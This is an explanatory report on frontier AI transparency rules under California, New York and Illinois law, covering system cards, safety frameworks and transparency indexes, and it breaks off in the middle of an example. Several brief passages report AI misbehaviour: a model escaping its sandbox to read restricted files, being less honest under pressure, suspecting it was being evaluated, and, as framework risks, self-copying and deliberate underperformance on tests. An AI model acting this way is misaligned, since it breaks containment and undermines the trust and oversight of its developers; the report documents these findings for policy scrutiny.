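# Transparency in Frontier AI Policy: What the Proposals Require and Who Supports Them

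## What can "transparency" mean when it is asked of an AI developer?

In AI policy, transparency means that the companies building AI models give other people information about those models: what they can do, how the company tested them, which dangers it found and what it did about them. The term covers very different practices. A company might publish a report on its own product, voluntarily or because a statute requires it, send a confidential summary to a state agency, or open its files to an outside auditor. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) divides the possible subject matter into upstream, model-level and downstream information, the last of which includes a system's effects on society. Three American states have passed narrower laws since 2025, which cover what the developers of the most powerful models must disclose about the most severe risks.

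### Frontier models and the companies that build them

Lawmakers call these models frontier models. The earliest of the three statutes, California's *SB 53* (2025), defines a foundation model as one that learned from a broad data set and that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training, including any later fine-tuning, used more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model or begun to. If the company and its affiliates together have annual revenue above $500 million, it is a large frontier developer and has heavier duties. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as substantially harmonized.

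Few companies come near the threshold. The research group Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), tracks five of the top frontier developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. Another law firm, Crowell & Moring, estimates in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* that a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations in 2026, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. People also use "frontier" more loosely to mean the most capable models at the time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, used the word this way and included models from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent.

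The statutes are about catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. This definition leaves out most of what people complain about in AI. For example, a chatbot that harmed thousands of users one at a time would not qualify, because no single incident would be large enough.

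### Why outsiders know less

A developer knows what data it used, which safety problems came up during training and how the model did on internal tests, while outsiders mostly know what the developer tells them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) treats this information asymmetry as one of the main obstacles to managing AI risk. Researchers cannot get around it by repeating the work, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had access to computing power equal to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. One million would be enough for dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at the same time.

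The gap is widest for models that a company uses internally. Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies have internal systems more capable than any they sell. The companies increasingly use these systems to do AI research. In autumn 2026 METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), pointed out that the estimate concerned an internal model, different from the one Anthropic released that November. The published account of the released model therefore would not have described the model METR's estimate concerned.

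Companies have good reasons for some of this secrecy, since they have trade secrets to protect and a detailed account of a safeguard can help people bypass it. But they withhold much more than these reasons justify. Bommasani and colleagues cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored major developers on what they disclosed. The average score was 34% for training data, 31% for measures to reduce risk and 15% for the effects of models once in use.

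### Six questions for any disclosure rule

In their advice to California on disclosure, Bommasani and colleagues named two core issues: what information a developer should disclose, and to whom. They also called transparency an instrumental goal that is often insufficient without some means of verification. The need for verification raises more questions. A proposal has to answer all six questions below before anyone can tell what it would require a company to do.

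1. Who discloses? A rule may bind every frontier developer, only the large ones, or only companies that volunteer.
2. What do they disclose? Raw test results, a summary of them and a description of the testing policy are three different things. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, found a "specification gap" in many proposals on training data: the disclosures on the list would not achieve the goal that the proposal gave for them.
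3. To whom? The reader may be the public, a regulator, an auditor or a business customer. Bommasani and colleagues would often put the public first, since citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to spot a harm.
4. When? Before release, at release, on a fixed schedule, or after something has gone wrong.
5. Who checks? It may be a government office, an auditor whom the company pays, or independent researchers. It may be nobody.
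6. What follows from silence or falsehood? The answers run from embarrassment to a civil penalty.

The answers conflict, and the hardest trade-off to avoid is between how much detail developers disclose and how many people see it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies disclose details such as how long internal models run without human steering and how much of the company's computing they use. Because competitors would also want this information, the paper recommends giving the public high-level summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties.

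Transparency measures for AI developers fall into seven kinds. Model cards and system cards each describe one model, the first in a short, standard form and the second in a longer account of capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. A safety framework is a company's published account of how it assesses and manages severe risks across its models. A statutory transparency report is a document that state law requires a developer to publish when it releases a new frontier model. Regulator documentation, which European Union law requires, is a file for an authority that the public need not see. In an incident report, a developer notifies an authority of a specified kind of dangerous event. Whistleblower protection bars employers from punishing staff who report dangers, and California's legislature counted it among the key instruments of transparency in its findings for SB 53. In an audit, an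 outsider checks either whether the company followed its own framework (a compliance audit) or whether the framework and safeguards are good enough (an adequacy assessment).

### One finding, four routes

Suppose a large frontier developer tests a model before release and finds that its advice on biology could bring a person with basic training meaningfully closer to making a known weapon. Bengio and colleagues record that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out such help for novices. In its *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, Anthropic judged that the model did have this ability. It also judged that the model fell short of a higher threshold, called CB-2, for replacing the rare experts whom a novel weapon would require. Anthropic released Fable to everyone with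 safeguards that block such requests, and gave vetted users Mythos, which has looser safeguards.

When no statute applies, a model card is voluntary, and the company discloses whatever it thinks fit, normally on the day of release. The state learns only what the public learns. Nobody has to check the card, and a company that leaves out a biology result breaks no disclosure rule. A full card can still tell outsiders a good deal. *Review of the CB risk determination*, which examines the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, agreed with Anthropic that the model probably fell short of CB-2. But outsiders could only follow the argument, not test its premises. The judgement relied on what may have been fewer than ten human experts, three of them for chemical weapons. On one automated test, the model may have had too few computing resources to show its full ability, and the reviewers could not be certain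 whether it did. Anthropic had brought in third parties on other risks, but disclosed no outside assessment of the biological and chemical ones.

Under California's SB 53, the company must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework, all before or when it releases a model. The law lets a system card serve as this report, so the company might publish the same document it would have published voluntarily. But if it leaves out required information, the state's Attorney General can sue, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and on reasonable grounds, and this rule would apply to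 a voluntary card as well.

The public still gets only a summary. The company may redact whatever it must to protect public safety, probably including details of a biology test, but it has to describe and justify the redactions where it safely can. It also sets the thresholds in its own framework, so it has a large say in whether the finding counts as a catastrophic risk. If the developer had revenue of $400 million instead of $600 million, its report would need to give the release date, languages, intended uses and a few other basics, but could omit the biology finding.

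SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a company makes a model available to others. If the developer responds to the finding by keeping the model for its own researchers, it does not have to publish a report. A large developer must still send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The public does not see these summaries, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law.

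It is unclear whether the state would learn of the biology result from this filing. The filing covers risk "resulting from internal use", so a finding that strangers could misuse the model belongs there only if the company has also considered, say, an employee misusing it. Charnock and colleagues observe that neither SB 53 nor the European Union's code of practice specifies what information about internal models a developer must disclose. The finding alone would not go to the state as a critical safety incident either, because California's list of such incidents covers only events that have already caused harm and one kind of deception by a model against its developer. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that actually result in harm.

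Transparency can also mean an audit, in which an independent third party checks the developer. Illinois became the first state to require one when Governor JB Pritzker signed its law on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the bill stood before final passage, the auditor may see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the company published. The auditor could therefore read the full biology results, and might be the only outsider who does. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company publishes a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and the state also receives the redacted copy.

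The public and the state would get an outside auditor's judgment on whether the company ran the tests and applied the safeguards it promised in its framework. They would not learn whether those safeguards are strong enough to stop a determined person, because a compliance audit does not require the auditor to assess that. A company that wrote a weak framework and followed it faithfully would probably pass. With one audit a year, the model could also be on sale for months before anyone outside the company had reviewed the records.

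### Agreeing on a word and agreeing on a rule

Someone who says "I support transparency" could have any of these arrangements in mind. Similarly, every household on a street might sign a petition for safer traffic when one family wants a sign asking drivers to slow down, another wants a speed camera and fines, and a third wants the road closed to lorries. Their agreement is nominal, meaning that they support the same word or goal but would not accept the same obligations. It would be substantive if they had all signed for a limit of 20 miles an hour, enforced by a camera and a fixed fine, because they would then support the same specified obligations, checks and penalties.

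Real agreement often falls between the two. Every household on the street might tolerate the sign, which doesn't compel drivers to do anything. The households would then share a policy, but it would be misleading to say they had settled how to control traffic.

Companies, legislators and campaigners who disagree about most of AI policy say they favour transparency from frontier developers. The question is whether the main supporters would all accept any one set of legally enforceable obligations that would limit what a developer may do.

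## What do companies publish of their own accord?

Developers published documents about their models for years before any state required them to. Most of these documents are cards for individual models or safety frameworks. They are the best evidence of how much developers disclose voluntarily.

### From model cards to system cards

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019. According to Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, they wanted a short document to accompany a trained model and give its basic details, its intended use, the data used to evaluate it, and any ethical concerns. Someone deciding whether to use the model for a particular job could read the card in a few minutes.

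A system card is much longer. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 ran to 319 pages, by Mowshowitz's count in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Most of the added length comes from safety testing. The company now has to explain to regulators, journalists and customers, in the same document, why it thought the model was safe to release.

The card for the next version, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which contains the biology finding described earlier, runs to just over 200 pages. Anthropic reports results on catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, harmful requests, the safety of the model when it acts as an agent, alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends), the model's apparent welfare, and general capabilities. Capabilities take up about 40 pages, model welfare 27, and training data less than one. Anthropic says it used a "proprietary mix" of public web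 pages, public and private datasets and text generated by other models, and it describes how its web crawler behaves, but it names no dataset and gives no quantities. Model details were the first thing a 2019 model card was supposed to contain, but *Behold Mythos!* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, listed the June models' parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

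Still, the September card includes findings unfavorable to Anthropic. The company disclosed that an outside partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox (a closed test environment) to read files it should not have reached. Anthropic also wrote that the model was less honest under pressure than its recent predecessors, and raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low. Much of the card, including the pages on political bias and model welfare, is unrelated to the catastrophic risks that SB 53 covers.

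Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. The biosecurity group SecureBio helped build the virology tests, the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics supplied a sequence-design challenge that 57 human specialists had also attempted, and METR tested the model's ability to do AI research. But Anthropic decided which tests counted, set the thresholds and interpreted the results. On two long virology tasks, its threshold for concern was 0.80. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87, and Anthropic took this as support for treating the model as able to help novices. On a test of running online influence campaigns, a version of the model without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed this result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to separate strong models and used simulated people as targets.

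Both judgements may well be correct, but a reader has no rule, fixed in advance, to check them against. Mowshowitz made this complaint about the November card for version 5.2, calling its threshold decisions "ultimately a function of vibes". He agreed with most of them, including the decision that the model fell short of the higher biology threshold, but wanted to know what score would have changed Anthropic's mind. He disputed the decision on AI research. One reason Anthropic gave for finding that earlier models had not crossed that threshold was that its pace of progress had not doubled in a sustained way. METR's estimate for an internal model close in capability to the released one was 1.9, but ranged as high as 3.

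Companies also decide how to present what they publish. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Anthropic had reported some safety regressions (results worse than an earlier model's) without emphasis, under a reassuring headline, and had stopped disclosing certain details about contaminated training data. The researchers saw comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and considered the problem common to the frontier companies. Companies can also change cards after publication. Two days after releasing the June card, Anthropic issued a new version that corrected several figures labeled with the wrong model's name.

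Outside testing reduces uncertainty but can't remove all of it. The UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR tested the model behind version 5.2 before its release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic reported that this model voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that it was being evaluated, and that this made its behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict.

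### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Anthropic's cards are unusually long, so they are a poor guide to the industry. The broadest comparison is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of a project that began in 2023. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. One of these points is for disclosing the five largest sources of licensed training data. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, its risks and how the company releases it. The remaining 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its usage policy.

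The team contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to write reports on themselves. For six others, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers compiled reports from public documents, using an AI agent to help search. Two researchers scored each indicator independently, agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could then contest their scores or supply more information, which raised the average company's total by almost 10 points. Scores therefore depend heavily on how much effort a company puts into reporting. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the others, partly because they disclosed information they had never published before.

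The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM came first with 95, followed by Anthropic with 46, Google with 41, OpenAI with 35 and Meta with 31 among the best-known developers. xAI and the image company Midjourney came last with 14 each. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business, although its disclosures gave away less than a frontier developer's would. IBM put the total cost of its model at $10 million, a small fraction of what a leading model costs.

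The average fell 17 points from 58 in 2024, but the two averages aren't directly comparable. The test became harder: 55 of the 100 indicators are new and only nine are unchanged. The set of companies also changed, and fewer of them wrote their own reports. Of the nine companies scored in both years, seven went down. Meta fell from 60 to 31, Mistral from 55 to 18 and OpenAI from 49 to 35, while IBM and the business-software company Writer rose. The new indicators affect these scores too. The firmest evidence of decline is in individual disclosures. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but didn't name one in 2025, and Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. Disclosure probably did get worse, but we can't tell from the index by how much.

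Companies disclosed the least about the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, earning 15% of the available points on average. They earned 25% for data on how people use their models, 26% for computing power and 29% for the effects of that use. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because capability results help sell a model, while risk results could help somebody sue. No company disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so readers cannot tell whether a model solved a problem or reproduced an answer from its training data.

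Companies that had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI scored 11.2 points higher on average than companies that hadn't. Wan and colleagues don't think the code caused the difference. The code came out halfway through their work, and penalties under the law behind it were still a year away. The groups are also small, with eight signatories (counting xAI, which signed only part of the code) and five non-signatories. Without IBM, one of the eight signatories, the gap shrinks to about four points.

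A 2026 edition would show whether the new laws have made a difference, but none seems to exist yet. The project's page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), lists the December 2025 edition as the current one. Wan, Klyman and colleagues' (2026) paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* reports the same edition.

### Late and missing cards

Companies have also released leading models without a card. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and called it its most capable model. Fortune (2025) reported on April 9 that Google had still not published a card, contrary to commitments it had made to the US government and at an international summit. xAI released Grok 4 that July without a model card, although it had committed in its safety framework to share evaluation results, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers'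 Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

OpenAI's case is more open to dispute. It released GPT-5.2 Pro on December 11, 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro on March 5, 2026. The card for GPT-5.4 Pro's release covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking. Parv Mahajan and a co-author noticed the gap by accident, after running a biology benchmark on the wrong model and getting a surprisingly high score. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026), they argued that GPT-5.2 Pro had probably been the best available model for some dual-use biology tasks for two months, with no published safety tests.

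Readers then pointed out that OpenAI had already explained its reasoning for earlier Pro models, and the two authors corrected their post. A Pro model appears to be the ordinary model with more computation, which lets it try several lines of reasoning in parallel. OpenAI had said that o3-pro used the same underlying model as o3, so the o3 card covered it. For GPT-5 Pro, it had said that results from the ordinary version were strong proxies. These explanations are reasonable, but OpenAI also ran its biology tests on GPT-5 Pro separately, on the grounds that the extra computation could raise scores and the ordinary model was already near a danger threshold. The same reasons for separate testing seem to apply to later Pro models, and outsiders don't know whether OpenAI tested them. When o3-pro came out, the policy researcher Miles Brundage wrote that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because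 it expected little change, it should have said so.

Mahajan and the co-author thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, but they could no longer assume that the top three American companies would publish a card for each of their best models.

### How a safety framework works

A card describes a decision the company has already made. In a safety framework, the company explains in advance how it will make such decisions, so that it is harder for the company to rationalize a release when a competitor is ahead.

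Companies first choose which risks to track and set a capability threshold for each, the level of ability at which a model would become dangerous without further protection. For example, Anthropic's lower biology threshold, CB-1, covers helping novices. Companies then test the model, usually at several points in training, to see whether it has reached the threshold.

If it has, the company must put matching safeguards in place. For CB-1, Anthropic uses classifiers that screen conversations in real time, controls on who can be exempted from them, rewards for people who report ways around them, and security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Ideally, a framework would also specify how well the safeguards have to work and commit the company to pause if it can't meet that standard.

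Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to release a model and shared the decision with the board. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but the company's leaders can act without the group's participation. A board committee can review the leaders' decisions, and the board can reverse them.

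Finally, the company can change the framework. It needs this power because the science of testing is still new, and some of today's thresholds and tests will turn out to be bad. Anthropic, for example, plans to drop one of its biology tests, in which a model must design DNA that evades screening, because it doubts that a good score means the design would work. But the same power lets a company move a threshold that a model is about to cross.

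### From Seoul to the current versions

Anthropic published its first framework in 2023. In May 2024, companies from across the industry committed at the AI Seoul Summit to publish their own. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares the Seoul commitments with later laws and finds that they share a core of identifying a model's dangerous capabilities, reducing the risks, and publishing the protocol for doing so. The Seoul commitments carried no penalty and, unlike most of the later rules, didn't protect whistleblowers. When Stelling and colleagues did their study, twelve companies had published frameworks, and six others, including Mistral and China's Zhipu AI, had promised to but hadn't. Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments.

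The frameworks of the five leading American developers share a basic design but commit the companies to quite different things. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is in its third version, which dates from February 2026. Anthropic publishes a system card with each release under this policy, and a periodic risk report covering all its models. The latest risk report came out in August 2026 and describes the company's position as of July 15.

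OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. It divides the danger of a model acting on its own into several risks, including that the model might copy itself or deliberately underperform on tests.

This account of the other three frameworks is based on Stelling and colleagues' study of the 2025 versions. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covered the widest range of risks of any in the study. The company said it aimed to inform governments if a model reached a "Critical Capability Level" and posed a material risk to public safety, but it did not commit to publishing the test results. Meta started from specific catastrophes, such as the fully automated takeover of a well-defended corporate network, and described how a model might bring each one about. Its process for adding new risks began only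 when a model could enable such a scenario from start to finish, so it could miss a model that supplied most of the steps. xAI also described concrete scenarios but was vague about who would decide whether to release a model and on what basis.

### Grading the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the French organisation SaferAI, assessed the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. They drew these from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. They scored each framework from 0 to 100% on each criterion, giving a company less credit for writing "we may consider" than for writing "we will". One researcher first scored the first three groups and another scored governance, then two more checked all the scores for consistency.

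Anthropic had the best overall score, at 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere had the worst, at 8%. The median was 18%. The table gives Stelling and colleagues' scores for the five developers above, with a separate column for the single criterion on external audit.

| Company | Overall | Treating risks | Governance | External audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 41% | 49% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 38% | 35% | 50% |
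| Meta | 21% | 20% | 15% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 27% | 12% | 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 16% | 10% |

Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational and accept that AI companies are bound to look bad beside industries that have had decades to learn from accidents. To avoid this problem, they also compare AI companies with each other. A company that adopted the best practice any AI company has already put in writing for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

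The rankings are less reliable than the general picture. Meta scored one point higher than Google DeepMind, but another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% because it also assessed what the companies did outside their frameworks. SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third. The researchers graded only what companies had written, so a company could score well by promising an audit and then hiring a poor auditor, or score badly despite being careful in private. Anthropic's scores are for its May 2025 policy, not the current version.

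All twelve frameworks share gaps that would remain if the scoring were slightly different. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Anthropic made one of the strongest commitments in the study, a third-party review about once a year, but that review was limited to whether the company had followed its procedures. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are better suited to helping companies improve their own practice than to letting others hold them to account.

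### Revisions in both directions

xAI provides the clearest case of a company loosening a commitment. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. The final version, from August 2025, did not. In between, xAI had released Grok 4, whose results on cybersecurity tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft. This doesn't prove that xAI removed the thresholds because of Grok 4. But an outsider could no longer point to a published number and ask why the company had released the model.

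Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to the risks it tracks. Wan and colleagues connect this to the EU's code of practice, which lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. They doubt that the code raised any company's transparency score, but they think it influenced what at least one company wrote.

A new version of a framework often strengthens some commitments and weakens others, and companies don't always explain the changes. Stelling and colleagues found several commitments that seemed to have weakened without clear justification. They ask companies for change logs that give reasons, because without them outsiders can't tell whether a company is sensibly correcting a commitment or backing away from it.

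### When the law adopted the framework

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework. Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a second document to meet this requirement, although they could have submitted the policies they already had.

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. It covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and the risk of a model sabotaging its developer's work or escaping control. It also describes the tiers Anthropic uses to rate a model's capabilities, how the company protects model weights and how it responds to incidents. Anthropic said the framework would be its compliance document for SB 53 and other regulation. It said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and set out what the company thinks best practice should be, even where this differs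 from the law.

OpenAI made a similar split on May 28, 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as both its framework under California law and the public summary of the fuller document that the EU code calls for. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included internal practices that go beyond legal requirements.

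The two documents overlap. In its September 2026 card, for instance, Anthropic applied the same biology thresholds under both of its frameworks. But breaking a commitment has different consequences depending on which document contains it. SB 53's penalties also apply to a developer that violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. A promise that appears only in the voluntary policy probably carries no such penalty, and the company can withdraw it without changing the compliance document. Stelling and colleagues had access to both of Anthropic's documents and graded the voluntary one because they considered it more comprehensive.

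Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and argues that the law stops companies from quietly abandoning their safety practices as models become more capable and competition increases. For the practices in the compliance document, the law improves on the Seoul commitments, which six companies ignored without legal penalty. However, developers still write that document themselves, and they can put their more demanding promises in their voluntary one instead.

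## What must developers disclose under California, New York and Illinois law?

California requires large developers to provide a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. New York and Illinois have copied most of these duties, often word for word, and from January 2027 they will also require large developers to register.

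SB 53 passed the California Assembly by 59 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Governor Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, and an amended version she had negotiated with lawmakers on March 27, 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the original article with one that uses California's thresholds and much of its wording.

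### Who has to disclose

All three laws use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. The California law, reproduced in full in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines revenue as gross revenue in the previous calendar year and counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, including any parent company. A small laboratory that belongs to a technology giant is therefore a large developer. Investment doesn't count as revenue, so a laboratory that has raised billions of dollars but sold very little is a smaller developer, whatever its model can do.

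A company that only uses, hosts or builds products on someone else's model isn't a frontier developer, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Fine-tuning someone else's model is a harder case, because a model's computing total includes both the original training and later fine-tuning. But under California's definition, a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, the threshold amount of computing power. A company that lightly retrains a downloaded model therefore seems to fall outside the law, even if the retraining removes the model's safeguards.

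Sharing a model with outsiders mainly so they can evaluate it or help develop it doesn't count as a release, so it doesn't require a transparency report. In Illinois, this exception also covers research. New York's law applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, which probably excludes few major models. It also exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. California's law doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government.

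In California, each company determines for itself whether it is a frontier developer. Outsiders will often be unable to check, because none of the documents the law requires has to state how much computing power was used in training. The legislature seems to have recognized this problem, because it told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and to aim for ones that people outside the company can verify. The department can only recommend changes. New York and Illinois will publish lists of registered large developers, so the public will at least know which companies accept that the law applies to them.

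### Ten subjects for a framework

The disclosure duties in SB 53 are in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects:

1. Using national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices.
2. Setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing whether a model has reached them.
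3. Applying safeguards in response to those assessments.
4. Reviewing the assessments, and whether the safeguards are adequate, before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company.
5. Using third parties to assess the risks and how well the safeguards work.
6. Updating the framework, and deciding when a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report.
7. Protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering.
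8. Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents.
9. Making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry all this out.
10. Assessing and managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

Most of these disclosure requirements would be familiar to a company that already had a framework. In its findings, the legislature called frameworks an industry best practice but judged that not all developers were reporting consistently or fully enough.

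### Describing an approach and meeting a standard

The company has to describe how it "approaches" each subject, but it doesn't have to meet any particular standard. For example, it can satisfy the seventh item, on the security of model weights, by describing its access controls and how it watches for intruders. A state standard might have required protection strong enough to stop a skilled criminal group, and somebody would have had to test whether the company had achieved it. The company also chooses its own thresholds, and the law doesn't prohibit it from releasing a model that crosses one. Nor does the law specify how many outside evaluators a company should use, how often, or what qualifications they need.

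The description does bind the company once it is public, because a large developer must comply with its own framework. If a company writes that an outside team will test every model for two weeks before release and then skips a test, it has broken the law. If it writes only that it will "consider external testing where appropriate", a violation would be very hard to prove. Specific commitments therefore carry more legal risk, which gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording, even though Stelling and colleagues gave companies more credit for firm wording.

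There is a reasonable case for writing the law this way. Tests go out of date quickly, and a threshold that legislators fixed in 2025 could be useless by now. SB 53's findings also mention using industry expertise, and the companies know the most about testing these models. The case is fairly strong for thresholds and tests but weaker for the security of weights, since organisations in other fields have protected valuable files for decades and security standards are already established.

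The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers the same ten subjects as California's law, but its wording is slightly stronger. A developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject. A bare promise to consider external testing where appropriate might fail this requirement because it contains no detail. The act doesn't define "in detail", so companies won't know how much is enough until the state issues guidance or challenges a company's framework. Illinois uses California's wording.

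### Changing the framework

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", so it may review the document and change nothing. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This rule is the same in all three states.

SB 53 partly answers the complaint that companies weaken their commitments without explaining why. If xAI had put its cybersecurity thresholds in a framework under the law and then removed them, it would have had to publish a reason. But the reason doesn't have to be good, the state doesn't have to approve the change, and the company can publish its reason afterwards. On a plain reading, a company could raise a threshold, release a model the next day that would have crossed the old one, and publish the new framework and its reasons four weeks later.

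### The report that comes with a release

A smaller frontier developer's transparency report only has to give the company's website, a way to contact the company, and the model's release date, supported languages, kinds of output (such as text or images), intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Most companies would put nearly all of this on a product page anyway. The report doesn't have to mention tests, dangers or safeguards.

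Large developers must also disclose fuller summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and of the role outside evaluators played. These summaries cover assessments carried out under the company's own framework, so the company may not have to report the result of a test that the framework doesn't require. A company that used no outside evaluators can report that. Companies can also leave out some dangerous answers their models give, because the definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model.

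The timing rule is firmer. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its model card. If the model was above the computing threshold, doing so now would break California law.

It is less clear how the duty applies to OpenAI's Pro models. It covers new frontier models and "substantially modified" versions of existing ones, and a large developer explains in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. Smaller developers don't have to write a framework, so they don't have to publish a criterion. SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro without its own card. If the Pro version is the same model running with more computation, OpenAI can argue that it was neither new nor modified, and the statute doesn't settle whether that is correct.

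California lets a system card or model card serve as the report, which saves companies from writing everything twice. But a reader may have to find a few required summaries in a document of 200 or 300 pages, with nothing to distinguish them from material the company added voluntarily and could drop next time.

Illinois has the same clause but also requires large developers to provide their summaries in a machine-readable format, so that people can verify claims about models more easily. The act doesn't define "machine-readable", and the system-card clause covers what the summaries contain but not their format, so it's unclear whether an ordinary PDF is enough or a company must publish a separate data file.

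### The same release by two companies

Suppose two companies release identical models across the United States on March 1, 2027. Each used 3 × 10^26 operations to train its model. In each company's tests, the model broke into a simulated corporate network without human help, and each company added a filter that blocks most requests for this kind of attack. One company had revenue of $400 million in 2026 and the other had $600 million.

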